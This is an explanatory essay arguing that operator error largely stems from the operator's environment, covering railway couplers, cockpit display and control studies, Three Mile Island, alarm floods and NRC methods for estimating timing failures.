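# Operator error as a product of the operator's environment: information, time and support

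## The claim, its origin, and what an operator needs in order to act correctly

Operator error is an action or omission, by a person who controls or supervises a technical system, that somebody later judges to have departed from what the situation required. The operator may be a pilot, a driver, a train controller or a nurse setting an infusion pump. Accident reports and newspapers have long used the term as an explanation, as in "the aircraft crashed because of pilot error". Since the mid-twentieth century, a growing number of engineers and psychologists have sought to explain the error itself by studying the operator's environment, meaning everything around the operator that shapes behaviour, including displays, controls, automation, procedures, training, staffing, workload, time limits and pressure from the organisation.

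In *Engineering a Safer World*, Nancy Leveson (2011), an engineer at MIT, goes through the assumptions behind traditional safety engineering and proposes a replacement for each. The old assumption about operators is that they cause most accidents, and that rewarding safe behaviour and punishing unsafe behaviour will reduce accidents significantly. She replaces this with the proposition that "operator behavior is a product of the environment in which it occurs", so reducing errors requires changing the environment.

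She makes claims of quite different strength in her supporting text. Hardly anyone would dispute the mildest, that surroundings always influence behaviour. She also claims that changing the environment works much better than reward and punishment, which evidence could support or contradict. Her strongest claim is that nobody can reduce human error for long without changing the environment. This leaves little room for choosing better operators or deterring errors with penalties. Evidence for the mildest claim does not establish the strongest, although writers on safety often move between them without saying so.

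### Kinds of error

In *Human Error* (1990), the psychologist James Reason sorted errors by where they arise between intention and action. Accident investigators in many industries use his terms. A slip is an action that does not go as the person intended, such as pressing the button next to the right one. A lapse is a failure of memory. A mistake is an action that follows a wrong plan, because the person has misread the situation or applied a rule that does not fit it. A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule, usually without intent to harm.

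American railwaymen knew most of these kinds of error long before they were named. *Prevention of Railroad Accidents* (McChord, 1913), a speech by a member of the federal Interstate Commerce Commission, describes how railway staff mishandled the written orders that kept trains apart. Station operators copied orders wrongly (a slip), and conductors and enginemen forgot them (a lapse) or misinterpreted them (a mistake).

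The distinction bears on the old assumption because reward and punishment act on intentions. Someone who slips or forgets already intended to do the right thing, and someone who makes a mistake believes at the time that the action is correct. A threat might make such people check more often, but it would also slow them down somewhat. Only a violation involves a choice that a threat could plausibly reverse, and even then the person can have little real choice. Railways with manual couplings made rules to protect shunters, the workers who join and separate wagons. *Automatic Couplings and the Safety of Railway Workers*, published by the International Labour Office in about 1924, reports that shunters had to break those rules every day. They often had to go between vehicles that were still moving, and strict obedience would "practically amount to sabotage".

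### The railway couplers

By then, the coupling of railway cars had already put the environmental view to a large practical test. Before 1900, according to the railway history site ORHF, an American railwayman coupled cars by stepping between them while they were still moving, holding an iron loop steady with his hands, and dropping a pin into place at the right moment. Leveson writes that managers blamed the resulting deaths on error and negligence, and held that they could do nothing except tell the men to be more careful. The railroads also opposed safety legislation, mostly because of its cost, according to McDonald's *The Federal Railroad Safety Program* (1993). Congress passed the Safety Appliance Act over their opposition in March 1893. The Act required couplers that joined on impact and that a worker could release without going between the cars. After two extensions, it came fully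 into force in August 1900.

Safety engineers would call the instruction to take care an administrative control, which works only if people follow it. They would call the automatic coupler an engineered control, a safeguard in the equipment that works whatever the operator does.

Leveson gives 16,000 railroad workers killed and 170,000 crippled in coupling accidents between 1888 and 1894, but those totals look like casualties from all causes. McChord gives 433 employee deaths from coupling in 1893, and seven years at that rate come to about 3,000. *Railway Carnage*, a newspaper item of the period, put employee deaths from all causes in 1891 at 2,660. Seven years at that rate come to about 18,600, which is much closer to Leveson's 16,000.

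The later decline is striking even at the lower figure. The economic historian Mark Aldrich gives rates for three years in *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970* (2001). The third row below is his total for American trainmen minus coupling and braking deaths.

| Deaths per 1,000 trainmen per year | 1889 | 1895 | 1901 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, coupling | 1.73 | 1.20 | 0.78 |
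| United States, braking | 3.25 | 2.44 | 2.03 |
| United States, all other causes | 3.54 | 2.81 | 4.54 |
| Britain, coupling | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.74 |

American coupling deaths per head fell by 55 per cent in twelve years. Braking deaths also fell, and the same Act had required power brakes, which spared men from riding on top of moving cars to turn hand brakes. Deaths from all other causes rose. If trainmen had become more careful, or their supervisors stricter, we would expect some improvement across all the dangers of the job, but deaths fell only where the equipment had changed.

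The Act was only partly responsible for the improvement. Aldrich notes that the new couplers and brakes also raised productivity, and that railroads had begun fitting them after 1888. In McDonald's yearly figures, coupling deaths among trainmen fell from 310 in 1893 to 181 in 1894, six years before the law was fully in force. They rose again to 272 in 1907, when the railroads employed far more trainmen. The injury rate fell further and more steadily, from about 49 per 1,000 trainmen in 1893 to 11 in 1908.

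British railways kept manual couplings, yet in 1889 their trainmen faced little more than half the risk that American trainmen did, and the government's inspecting officers considered the companies' rules a sufficient safeguard. The American link and pin was exceptionally dangerous, so replacing it had an exceptionally large effect. By 1911 every car and locomotive in McChord's count had an automatic coupler. Deaths per million pieces of equipment had fallen from 333 in 1893 to 87, but 209 employees still died in coupling accidents that year.

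### Missiles without pilots

Aviation came to the same idea later. Leveson reports that the US Air Force lost 7,715 aircraft between 1952 and 1966, with 8,547 people killed, and that pilots got most of the blame. Psychologists had already traced some wartime "pilot errors" to cockpit layout. In the 1950s some aerospace engineers went further and argued that safety, like performance or structural strength, has to be designed into an aircraft. They gave seminars and wrote papers, but the Air Force took little notice.

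When the US Air Force began to build intercontinental ballistic missiles, the liquid-fuelled rockets often blew up, with devastating results. No pilot was aboard, so the accidents could not be attributed to pilot error. Investigators traced a large share of these early accidents to deficiencies in design, operations and management. The discipline of System Safety grew out of this work, and Leveson (2020) writes in *Safety III* that American aerospace and defence have used it for some seventy years.

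Accidents continued with missiles, which had no pilots, so the Air Force could no longer end its investigations by blaming the pilot, as it usually had. This does not prove that pilots had been blameless in earlier accidents, because missiles and manned aircraft fail in different ways.

### Cause or symptom

In *The Field Guide to Human Error Investigations* (2002), the human factors researcher Sidney Dekker contrasts two views an investigator can take. In the old view, human error is the cause of accidents. Complex systems are basically safe and need protection from unreliable people, so the remedies are retraining, tighter procedures, more technology, and the removal of the "bad apples". In the new view, error is a symptom of trouble deeper in the system, and the investigator starts from it to find out why the action made sense to the person at the time. David Woods, whom Leveson quotes,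 similarly describes accidents as a drift toward failure, in which defences erode under production pressure and change.

One of Dekker's cases shows why it matters whether an investigation stops at the operator's error, as the old view allows, or also examines the operator's environment. A jet carrying VIPs had a fault in its pitch control, the system that points the nose up or down. During a descent it began to oscillate violently, and seven passengers who were not strapped in died. Prosecutors charged the pilots, who had treated a warning light as a false alarm and had not switched on the seat-belt sign at the top of the descent, as the procedure required. But the aircraft had flown with the same fault for a long time and had behaved normally with the light on. No checklist told the crew how to respond to the light. Slowing to below 260 knots would have avoided the oscillations, but no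 manual included that instruction. The pilots' environment also discouraged use of the seat-belt sign, because the furniture encouraged people to hold meetings in flight and the person in the back typically employs the pilot. If the airline had dismissed the two pilots and changed nothing else, the next crew would have faced the same warning light with no more guidance.

Dekker's rule of thumb is that an explanation is unfinished if it still depends on somebody's negligence or complacency. This is good advice for an investigator under pressure to close a file, but it has a weakness as a theory. The rule excludes negligence and complacency as final answers, so their absence from a finished explanation can't count as a discovery. Anyone who keeps asking why will eventually reach some feature of the environment, so cases like the VIP jet illustrate the environmental view better than they test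 it. The couplers come closer to a test, because deaths might not have fallen after the equipment was changed.

### The 70 to 80 per cent figure

People who defend the old assumption usually cite a statistic, such as that pilot error causes 70 to 80 per cent of aircraft accidents, or that unsafe acts by workers cause 85 per cent of accidents at work. Leveson gives several reasons for distrusting such numbers, some stronger than others.

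The less investigators know about an accident, the more likely they are to attribute it to the operator. Leveson cites, via the sociologist Charles Perrow, an Air Force study in which "pilot error" was a convenient label for mishaps whose real cause was uncertain, complex or embarrassing. Investigators who trace a chain of events backwards also tend to stop at the last person to touch the controls, because a bad design decision made years earlier doesn't appear among the events in the minutes before the crash. Railway statistics had the same problem from the start. In McDonald's table of employee deaths for 1888 to 1892, "operating negligence" accounts for more than half, but he warns that without uniform reporting nobody can say how accurate that classification was.

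Counts of operator error are also too high because operators' actions are recorded when they do harm but seldom when they prevent it. Operators also have to step in when a system reaches the limits of its behaviour, often in situations that the designer didn't foresee and the training didn't cover, so their failures are concentrated where success was least likely. Hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as foreseeable once one knows it, raises the count further.

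The most damaging point is that the figure lacks a comparison. Operators almost never follow written procedures exactly. Even in nuclear power plants, researchers repeatedly find that they modify their instructions, and the changes usually look rational given the workload and the timing. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish pioneer of the field, separated the normative procedure, the one on paper, from the effective procedure that people normally use. Suppose, purely for illustration, that crews depart from some written rule on 75 per cent of uneventful flights. Investigators who comb through the records of crashed flights will then find a departure in about 75 per cent of those as well, even if such departures make no difference to safety. What one needs to know is the ratio

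P(departure | accident) ÷ P(departure | no accident)

and accident statistics supply only the first term. With 75 per cent in both places the ratio is 1, and the departures carry no information about risk. If only 10 per cent of uneventful flights contained a comparable departure, the ratio would be 7.5. The departures would then mark out dangerous flights, although one would still have to ask why the crews had made them.

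Operators' actions can still matter. Dekker holds that an accident needs several factors, each necessary and only jointly sufficient. On that account, a pilot's action could be a necessary factor in 80 per cent of a set of crashes, and a flaw in design or organisation a necessary factor in 90 per cent of the same set. Both figures can be true because a crash can involve both factors, and neither is enough to determine where safety spending would do the most good.

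### The operator as a controller

To improve an operator's environment, a designer needs to know what a good one provides. Leveson bases her answer on control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with keeping a process within limits. A thermostat, for example, compares a sensor reading with a target temperature and turns the heater on when the room is too cold and off when it reaches the target. Any controller, including a human operator, needs four things: a goal, a way to act on the system, a model of the process, and a way to observe the system's state. The operator's model, usually called the process model, is a mental picture of what state the system is in and how it will respond. The operator's observations are feedback, the information needed to keep that picture correct.

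Leveson treats time separately, in terms of lags. A valve responds late to a command, the process takes a while to change, and sensors report only at intervals. For a human operator, time should count as a fifth condition, because a person can have the other four and still need more time than the situation allows.

Treating the operator as a controller need not mean treating a person as a machine, though Leveson has been inconsistent about whether engineers do so. In 2011 she complained that they tend to equate people with machines and to count a human "failure" like the failure of a part. Nine years later she responded to the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel's version of the same complaint by demanding examples. The loop is just a way to ask what the operator was missing when a particular error occurred.

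An operator with no clear goal, or with two goals that conflict, makes trade-offs that afterwards look like bad judgement or violations. Dekker describes an airline crew who accepted a more direct approach to a different runway because they were late and had many connecting passengers on board. They rushed, landed badly and damaged the aircraft. The investigator said that real pilots are immune to such pressures. Dekker disagrees and adds that the organisations employing pilots would not want them to be immune.

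Operators who lack the authority or means to act correctly either omit the action or improvise one that carries its own risks. A railwayman using a link and pin had to go between the cars to do his job. The crew of the VIP jet could light the seat-belt sign, but they had little power to make an employer sit down. Dekker notes that people don't always have authority that matches their responsibility.

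A wrong process model leads to what Reason calls mistakes, competent actions that would suit a system in a different state. The captain of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* believed the doors to the car deck were shut, and left the mooring with them open. Software can fail for the same reason. When the landing legs of the Mars Polar Lander unfolded, a sensor produced a spurious signal. The program registered the signal as touchdown and shut off the descent engines while the craft was still in the air. Nobody would blame the program's error on carelessness, which is a reason to be cautious about blaming the captain's error on it.

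Feedback should have corrected such models, and when it is absent or misleading the operator may act wrongly with full confidence. Leveson describes an Air Force system with two relief valves, the second as a backup for the first. An operator sent the command to open the first valve, and both the position indicator and the "open" light came on, but the valve had stayed shut. The circuit behind the lights detected only that power had reached the valve, not whether it had opened. The operator therefore had no reason to open the backup, and the system exploded. An extensive risk assessment had correctly found that both valves were unlikely to fail together, but it did not cover the wiring of the light.

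An operator who is short of time either takes the right action too late or takes a hasty one instead. The operator needs time to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and act, and the system then takes time to respond. If these times add up to more than the time available before harm becomes unavoidable, even a perfect operator will fail.

Slips fit this scheme poorly, because a person who has all five things may still reach for the wrong switch. A designer can make slips rarer by separating the switches. A designer can also limit the harm by ensuring that operators notice and reverse an error in time, and Leveson calls this designing for error tolerance. But some variation in human performance will remain in any environment. Leveson partly concedes this when she describes errors as an integral part of keeping a skill at its best, since people who aim for speed and smoothness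 find the limit by occasionally crossing it.

### How the models drift apart

An accurate process model does not stay accurate unless it is updated. Leveson distinguishes the designer's model, the operator's model and the actual system, and describes how they come to differ.

The designer forms a model of the plant before it exists, and so works with ideals and averages. The design may assume an average closing time for a valve, but each real valve closes a little faster or slower because of differences in manufacturing. Construction adds further differences, and the plant then changes with age, repair and modification. The training and written procedures are based on the designer's model, and managers revise them from time to time, always somewhat late.

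Operators start from that training and then learn from the plant itself by trying things, watching the response and adjusting. In Leveson's view, this makes human operators valuable, but it also means that they sometimes learn where a boundary is by crossing it. When an operator departs from the procedure because the designer's model is out of date, and the result is good, colleagues consider it part of the job. The same kind of departure is called operator error if the operator's own model turns out to be wrong, even if that model was reasonable given the information available.

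Sometimes one part of a system changes and nobody tells the people who depend on it. Leveson calls this asynchronous evolution, a term she borrows from the French researcher Jacques Leplat. In 1998 controllers lost contact with the solar observatory SOHO, partly because nobody had told the operators about a functional change in a procedure for spinning down its gyroscopes. More experience with the old procedure would not have helped them.

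### Two aborted landings

The five conditions also explain why the same decision can be safe in one place and hazardous in another. On an American aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor may abort a landing. The political scientists Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini saw this as a sign of a high-reliability organisation, their term for one that stays safe partly because it trusts the judgement of people at the front line. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) accept that sailors have this authority but dispute the conclusion La Porte and Consolini drew from it.

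The sailor needs the authority because there is no time to consult a chain of command. The sailor may stop a landing but may not order one. Stopping a landing sends the aircraft into a go-around, in which the pilot climbs away and comes back for another attempt. A carrier usually operates with little other traffic nearby, so the airspace above it is almost always clear for the climb. The sailor can therefore act well on a very small process model, which has to cover the deck and the approaching aircraft, both in plain view, but not the rest of the fleet.

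A pilot who sees danger on the runway at a busy city airport should also go around, and Leveson does not suggest otherwise. But she reports near misses in which an aircraft going around came too close to another taking off from a perpendicular runway. The pilot has the same goal and authority as the sailor, and about as little time, but lacks a model that includes the other runway and gets no feedback that would help build one in the seconds available. Leveson does not say how many of these near misses occurred, so the size of the risk is unclear, but the mechanism does not depend on the pilot's skill.

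Dulac and colleagues add that the carrier is a poor general model for safety. Its landing accident rate is high compared with many other high-risk activities, and La Porte and Consolini studied it in peacetime, when crews could delay or cancel flying in bad weather without serious consequences. The sailor's decision is safe because the system is loosely coupled, which means that a change in one part does not quickly disturb the others. Air traffic control is loosely coupled in much the same way. It divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft well apart, so controllers can correct a mistake before it does harm. There is less room for correction where two runways cross. Leveson therefore looks for remedies from the people who run the airport and the airspace: different landing and take-off procedures, new runways, or a different distribution of traffic.

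## Information: displays, controls and alarms

A pilot going around at a busy airport has no display of the perpendicular runway. In other accidents, the machine had the information the operator needed, or something close to it, but the operator didn't learn it. A sensor has to measure some property of the machine, a signal has to carry the measurement, and a display has to present it. The operator then has to attend to the display and interpret it correctly. A fault at any of these steps can leave the operator with a wrong process model and no reason to doubt it.

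Paul Fitts, a psychologist, and Richard Jones, an Air Force captain, collected pilots' accounts of instrument failures for the U.S. Air Force's *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (1947). In one fighter, a broken tachometer, the gauge of engine speed, read 500 revolutions a minute at full take-off power. The pilot believed it, pushed the throttle and propeller controls to their emergency settings, and ran the engine at over 3,000 revolutions a minute for three or four minutes. In a transport aircraft, the radio operator switched off an electrical inverter because it disturbed his reception, which disabled the pilot's remote compass. The pilot did not find out until he was well off course.

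Displays can also fail without operators noticing at first. Leveson describes a nuclear plant that replaced its old alarm display with a digital one. When the old display failed, its screens went blank and the operators knew at once. The new display's screens froze instead, so the operators took longer to realise that their alarm system had stopped working.

A working display doesn't help someone who is attending to something else. One pilot in the U.S. Air Force study was concentrating on his flight instruments and tuned his radio by volume alone. He ignored the station's identification signal and tried to navigate by the wrong station. Other pilots looked at the right dial but misunderstood it. The numbers on the directional gyro, which shows the aircraft's heading, left out the final zero, so a pilot who meant to fly a heading of 21 degrees might fly 210, almost the opposite direction.

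### What pilots said about their instruments

Fitts and Jones began their research late in 1945. They asked pilots to describe in detail an error they had made, or seen someone else make, in reading an instrument, detecting a signal or understanding instructions. They interviewed fifty pilots individually, recording the interviews on magnetic wire, and fifty more in groups of five to ten. Pilots also returned 524 printed forms, of which 187 described an instrument error. All the reports were anonymous, which presumably made them franker. The reports yielded 270 errors in nine categories.

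| Type of error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading a dial with several pointers, or a pointer and a window | 18% | Altimeter wrong by 1,000 feet |
| Reversal | 17% | Steepening a bank while trying to level the wings |
| Missing or misunderstanding a signal | 14% | Confusing two warning lights |
| Poor legibility | 14% | Dirty marks on a trim control |
| Mistaking one instrument for another | 13% | Reading engine speed as manifold pressure |
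| Trusting a broken instrument | 9% | The tachometer that read 500 |
| Misreading a scale | 6% | Flying 210 degrees instead of 21 |
| Illusion | 5% | Feeling a roll while flying level |
| Forgetting to check | 4% | Not setting the gyro by the magnetic compass |

The most common single error was misreading the altimeter by exactly 1,000 feet. Thirty-six pilots described it, and it made up 13 per cent of the errors collected. Altimeters of the period covered about 40,000 feet in steps of 20 feet. One pointer could not show 2,000 steps on a dial less than three inches wide, so the instrument had three pointers, for hundreds, thousands and tens of thousands of feet. The hundreds pointer went round once every 1,000 feet, so it was in the same place at 1,800 feet as at 2,800. Only the thousands pointer showed the difference clearly, and pilots sometimes misread it.

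Most of these pilots thought they were higher than they were, which is the dangerous kind of error. One pilot, practising night landings in a B-29 bomber, flew the whole circuit 1,000 feet too low. He hit the ground short of the runway, luckily in an open field, bounced, and managed to keep flying.

Two years later, Fitts (1949), in *Psychological Aspects of Equipment Design*, set out a general explanation, crediting the theory behind it to his colleague Walter Grether. The chance of misunderstanding a display, on this account, rises in proportion to the number of separate steps needed to read it. If each of n steps carries a small and independent chance q of error, the chance of at least one error is

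1 − (1 − q)ⁿ ≈ nq

so three pointers with a 1 per cent risk each give about 3 per cent. A designer can lower the total by removing a step, without making the pilot any more careful.

Reversal errors have a different explanation. An artificial horizon has a bar that stays parallel to the real horizon, so the bar tilts right when the aircraft banks left. Its designers expected pilots to see the bar as part of the world outside. But a pilot who can't see out tends to treat the cockpit as the fixed background and the small moving bar as the aircraft. He then tries to level the bar and steers the wrong way. Fitts cites two experiments, one English and one American, in which novices made fewer errors when the moving part stood for the aircraft.

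### Did experience help?

Fitts and Jones concluded that errors in reading instruments were not confined to any group of pilots or any level of experience. Of the 230 errors for which they knew the person's role, first pilots had made 125 and cadets 48. These figures show that experienced pilots made the same kinds of error as beginners. We can't tell from them whether experience made a difference, because nobody counted how often each group read an instrument correctly. First pilots may have made more of the errors because they did more of the flying.

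The shares in the table have the same weakness, because they cover only errors that pilots noticed, remembered and survived. Fewer of the printed forms described instrument errors than control errors, and Fitts and Jones could not tell whether pilots made fewer instrument errors or just failed to notice them. They had also assumed from the start that many "pilot errors" were really due to design. They thought better design could eliminate most of the instrument errors, but admitted that the necessary change was obvious for only a few.

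In an experiment of the kind the survey lacked, Grether measured how fast and how accurately 97 Air Force pilots and 79 college men who had never flown could read printed pictures of nine altimeter designs. Fitts reports almost identical results from both groups. Across the nine designs, the correlation between the groups was 0.99 for average reading time and 0.93 for errors, so both groups tended to have trouble with the same designs. The differences between designs were much larger than the differences between groups. A plain row of digits produced the fastest and most accurate readings.

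Experience helped a little. On the standard three-pointer altimeter, the pilots made substantially fewer errors of two of the seven kinds that Grether distinguished. A printed test also cannot measure whether an experienced pilot would be quicker to suspect an implausible reading in the air. But Grether's experiment is much better evidence that design affects errors than the survey is, because he knew how many readings people had attempted.

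In *Fitts and Jones' Analysis of Pilot Error*, Flach, Larish and Weinstein (1989) put adapted versions of the 1947 questions to people about flying, driving and using computers. The categories for control errors carried over better than those for instrument errors, and errors with car controls closely resembled errors with computers. Ciavarelli, writing in *Flight Safety Digest* in 2001, found that crews still misread instruments and selected the wrong switch. Modern cockpits had added the difficulty of keeping track of the automatic systems' modes.

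### Controls that feel alike

In their other 1947 study, Fitts and Jones analysed 460 errors in using aircraft controls, again from interviews and written reports. According to Walsh's *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer*, the pilots had operated the wrong control, adjusted the right one badly, forgotten to use it, or been unable to reach it in time. Nearly all pilots, whatever their skill or experience, reported sometimes making such errors. Until then, the Air Force had generally left faulty equipment to engineers, and pilots' errors to the people who selected and trained pilots. Fitts and Jones wanted engineers to deal with both. Their evidence was again limited because they had no count of the times when pilots used the controls correctly.

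The best-known case in this field dates from the Second World War, when pilots of B-17 bombers and some other types kept crashing on landing, although the aircraft were in working order and the pilots were well trained. Alphonse Chapanis, the first psychologist at the Air Force's medical laboratory in Ohio, examined the cockpits. He found that the controls for the flaps and the landing gear were nearly identical, sat side by side, and were used one after the other. A pilot under stress who meant to raise the flaps could easily retract the wheels instead. Pilots of the C-47 transport, where the two controls were some way apart and worked differently, didn't make this error.

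According to UX Magazine, the manufacturers could not easily move the controls on existing aircraft. Chapanis instead fixed a small rubber-tyred wheel to the landing-gear lever and a wedge to the flap lever, so that a pilot could feel which one he was holding before he moved it. Walsh reports that the confusion virtually disappeared, and that the shaped levers became standard around the world after the war. She gives no accident figures, but the C-47 is still useful evidence because its pilots flew in the same air force and the same war. Many aircraft now also have an engineered control, such as a gear handle that the pilot must pull out before moving it.

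The direction in which a control moves also affects how many errors people make. Fitts reports an experiment at Cambridge in which people used a lever to follow a marker that moved up and down. They made an average of 3 errors in 60 trials when pushing the lever up moved the marker up, and 8 when they had to push it down to move the marker up. The groups were small, with ten people for each arrangement, but the result suggests that a design can add errors even when it hides no information from the operator.

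Differences between cockpits can cause trouble even when each layout is reasonable. In one case from the U.S. Air Force study, a pilot who had flown the B-26 for several months was taking off in a B-25. He reached up to the ceiling for the rudder trim, where it is in the B-26. The co-pilot mistook the movement for the signal to raise the wheels. An engine coughed at about the same moment, and the pilot cut the throttles. The aircraft slid on its belly to the end of the runway, and the four men aboard got out safely.

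### Lights that show a command

The Air Force operator who failed to open a backup relief valve had a light that showed only that power had reached the first valve. Leveson says this kind of wiring is common and has played a part in a surprising number of accidents. Such a light comes on whether the valve moves or sticks, so it adds nothing to what the operator already knew after giving the command. But people naturally take it as confirmation that the valve moved.

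The same flaw contributed to the worst accident in American commercial nuclear power. On 28 March 1979, the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its normal supply of feedwater, which carries heat away from the reactor's cooling system. Pressure rose, a relief valve opened as it should, and the reactor shut down automatically. When the pressure fell, the valve stuck open. About 32,000 gallons of cooling water, more than a third of the system's capacity, poured out through it in the first 100 minutes.

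The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that the light for the valve showed only that the signal to close had been sent. The operators therefore believed that the valve was shut and that the system was not losing water.

Another gauge seemed to support this belief. The plant had no direct measurement of the water level in the reactor vessel, so the operators judged it from the level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the cooling system. Because the valve at the top of the pressurizer was open, the level there rose even as the reactor lost water. The operators had been trained not to let the pressurizer fill completely, so they cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water. This would have been sensible if the valve had been closed, but with it open, the reactor kept losing water and part of the core melted.

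Other instruments showed signs of the leak. BTW Media lists an unusually hot drain pipe, rising radiation in the containment building, a sump filling with water, and falling pressure in the cooling system. But the relief valve had been leaking before the accident, so the operators were used to a hot drain pipe and could attribute the heat to that earlier leak. They did eventually reach the right conclusion and close a second valve further down the line, but much too late, 2 hours and 22 minutes after the first had stuck.

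The President's Commission found that some of the operators' decisions and actions were improper and turned what should have been a minor incident into a serious accident. It also found that equipment failures had helped to prevent the operators from recognising the state of the plant, and that their training had left them unprepared. These findings are compatible. The core would probably have survived if the operators had left the pumps running, but they would have had much less reason to turn the pumps down if the light had shown the valve's position.

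### Alarm floods

The control room also had too much information that night. The President's Commission found that more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes and that the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Some key indicators were where the operators could not see them. According to Leveson, the computer's printed record of events ran hours behind and at one point jammed. The commission concluded that the room might be adequate for normal operation but was seriously deficient in an accident.

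A single fault can push dozens of temperatures, pressures and levels past their limits and set off an alarm for each. Engineers call this an alarm flood, and it tends to happen when operators most need to think. Before the 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, two operators received 275 alarms in eleven minutes, or one every 2.4 seconds. Most of these alarms may have been correct, but nobody can read, understand and act on alarms at that rate. The pilots of the two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft that crashed in 2018 and 2019 also faced several alerts at once.

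ISA-18.2, a standard for the process industries, treats an average of about one alarm every ten minutes as acceptable for one operator and about two as the most an operator can manage. More than ten in ten minutes counts as a flood. An average can be misleading. Leveson complains that operators in many plants get five to seven alarms an hour, which would be acceptable under the standard if they arrived evenly. But the same plant could be quiet for weeks and then produce a hundred alarms in five minutes.

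Alarms can also become uninformative during normal operation. A shift supervisor at Three Mile Island testified to the President's Commission that there had never been fewer than 52 alarms lit in the control room. With that many lit, an operator who responded to every alarm would have time for little else, and a new one would be hard to notice.

False alarms also reduce operators' trust. To give early warning, an alarm limit has to be close to the normal operating point, where ordinary fluctuations will cross it. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that a computer checks a limit 100,000 times and a real fault is present in 100 of those checks. The alarm catches 99 of the faults but also goes off in 5 per cent of the other checks, which adds 4,995 false alarms. Only about one alarm in fifty is then real. An operator who learns to doubt the alarm will nearly always be right, but investigators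 will hear about the time the operator dismissed a real one.

Leveson recommends that designers keep false alarms to a minimum, make urgent alarms look or sound different from routine ones, and show which condition set off each alarm. One error message on the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses, meant that the dose was either too low or too high, without showing which. Operators could clear a message and continue treatment up to five times by pressing a single key, and the machine did not distinguish trivial errors from dangerous ones.

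### Present, but not noticed

The record of an accident often includes a reading that would have prevented it, but this does not prove that the operators should have used it. At Three Mile Island, operators told the President's Commission that a maintenance tag had covered an indicator light for one of the valves on the emergency feedwater line. An investigator could list that light among the available data even though a person standing at the panel could not see it. It is fair to fault an operator who had plenty of time but never looked at a clear and reliable gauge, because the design of the gauge does not explain that error.

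People are less likely to notice information in plain view when they are busy. Fitts describes a 1939 study of road signs that measured this effect. With unlimited time, people could recognise a 24-inch warning symbol from 800 feet or more. The researchers then had people drive along an unfamiliar road and call out each sign as soon as they saw it. Although these drivers were looking for signs, which most drivers are not, they called out at between 200 and 400 feet. At 60 miles an hour, that gives a driver about two to five seconds before reaching the sign, compared with nine at 800 feet.

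An investigator also knows the outcome, and Dekker, whom Leveson cites on this point, warns that hindsight makes us misjudge how prominent the data were at the time. To judge more fairly, an investigator would ask where the operator was looking and why, whether the reading differed from what that operator saw every day, and what else was competing for attention. The hot drain pipe did not differ from what the operators saw every day, but the falling pressure is harder to excuse. A missing signal is especially easy to overlook, since people rarely notice that something has not happened.

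Adding a display or an alarm for whatever the operator missed before an accident can help, but each addition competes for the operator's attention with everything already there. Some aircraft had an alert that sounded as they approached their assigned altitude. A US government report drew on thousands of near accidents that crews and ground staff had reported voluntarily, and recommended disabling the alert on all but a few long flights. Pilots had begun to rely on the sound and paid less attention to their altitude, so they overshot it more often. They rarely did so in bad weather, when they were most attentive. As with the reports of Fitts and Jones, voluntary reports leave out the errors that were avoided, so nobody knows how many overshoots the alert prevented.

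Computer displays can also reduce how much the operator sees at once. In a process-industry study cited by Leveson, most operators found them harder to use than the old instrument panels, particularly for getting an overview. A panel shows everything at a glance, but on a computer the operator has to choose a page, and so has to suspect a problem before looking for it.

No display format is best for every purpose. Grether's row of figures was best for reading an exact altitude, but Leveson points out that changing digits make it hard to notice a trend, which is easier to see with a pointer on a dial. Fitts reports an experiment that found a similar trade-off between tables and graphs of the same data. When the answer was printed in the table, people solved about 11 problems a minute with the table and 5.5 with the graph. When they had to estimate between the printed values in two directions,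 they solved 0.8 problems a minute with the table and 3.8 with the graph. A designer therefore has to start from the decision the operator will make and what else the operator will be doing at the time.

*Psychological Research on Equipment Design* (Fitts, 1947) quotes a wartime pilot who described landing on instruments by following a radio beam. Everything was routine until he passed over the radio station. In the few seconds before he reached the field, he had to lower the wheels and flaps, change the pitch of the propellers and make his radio calls, all while staying on the beam. Nine times out of ten, he said, the wheels and flaps came down all right but he ended up off the beam, even though he could hear the signal the whole time.

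## Time: when a task needs longer than the situation allows

The wartime pilot who ended up off the beam had the information he needed but too little time to use it. The time required to prevent harm, counting both the operator and the machine, is a sum of stages:

T_required = t_notice + t_diagnose + t_decide + t_act + t_response

The operator runs out of time whenever T_required > T_available.

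The last stage, the machine's own response, is easy to forget. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tells its analysts to count the time until the plant reaches a safe condition, not just until somebody opens a valve. If a crew has to cool a reactor below a certain temperature, the cooling may take far longer than operating the controls.

The NRC measures the time available from when the operator receives and acknowledges a cue. If a leak will do irreversible damage after 30 minutes and the alarm sounds after 12, the crew has 18 minutes. A poor display can delay the cue, which leaves the crew less time, and can also slow the diagnosis. A crew that is slow with one task also has less time for the next.

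### The chance of running out of time

Neither quantity is a fixed number, because crews work at different speeds and faults develop differently. The NRC's method for estimating human error, IDHEAS-ECA (the Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment), treats both as probability distributions. It defines timing failure as

P_t = P(T_required > T_available)

and combines this with P_c, the probability that people err even when they have enough time, for example by misunderstanding the situation or choosing the wrong action:

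P = 1 − (1 − P_c)(1 − P_t)

Analysts calculate P_t by assuming that people work at their normal pace. If time pressure makes people more likely to choose the wrong action, analysts include that effect only in P_c to avoid counting it twice.

For the time required, the NRC recommends a lognormal distribution. This is a lopsided curve in which most crews finish near the median, a few take much longer, and nobody takes less than zero. It has two parameters, the median m and a measure of spread, σ. If the time available is a fixed number T, then

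P_t = 1 − Φ(ln(T/m) / σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

A hypothetical operator has 60 seconds to deal with a fault. The median time required is 40 seconds and σ is 0.6, so ln(60/40)/0.6 is 0.68 and the chance of failure is about 25 per cent. If the fault also sets off several other alarms, and sorting them out raises the same operator's median to 70 seconds, the chance of failure rises to about 60 per cent. If a designer then doubles the time available, it falls to about 18 per cent.

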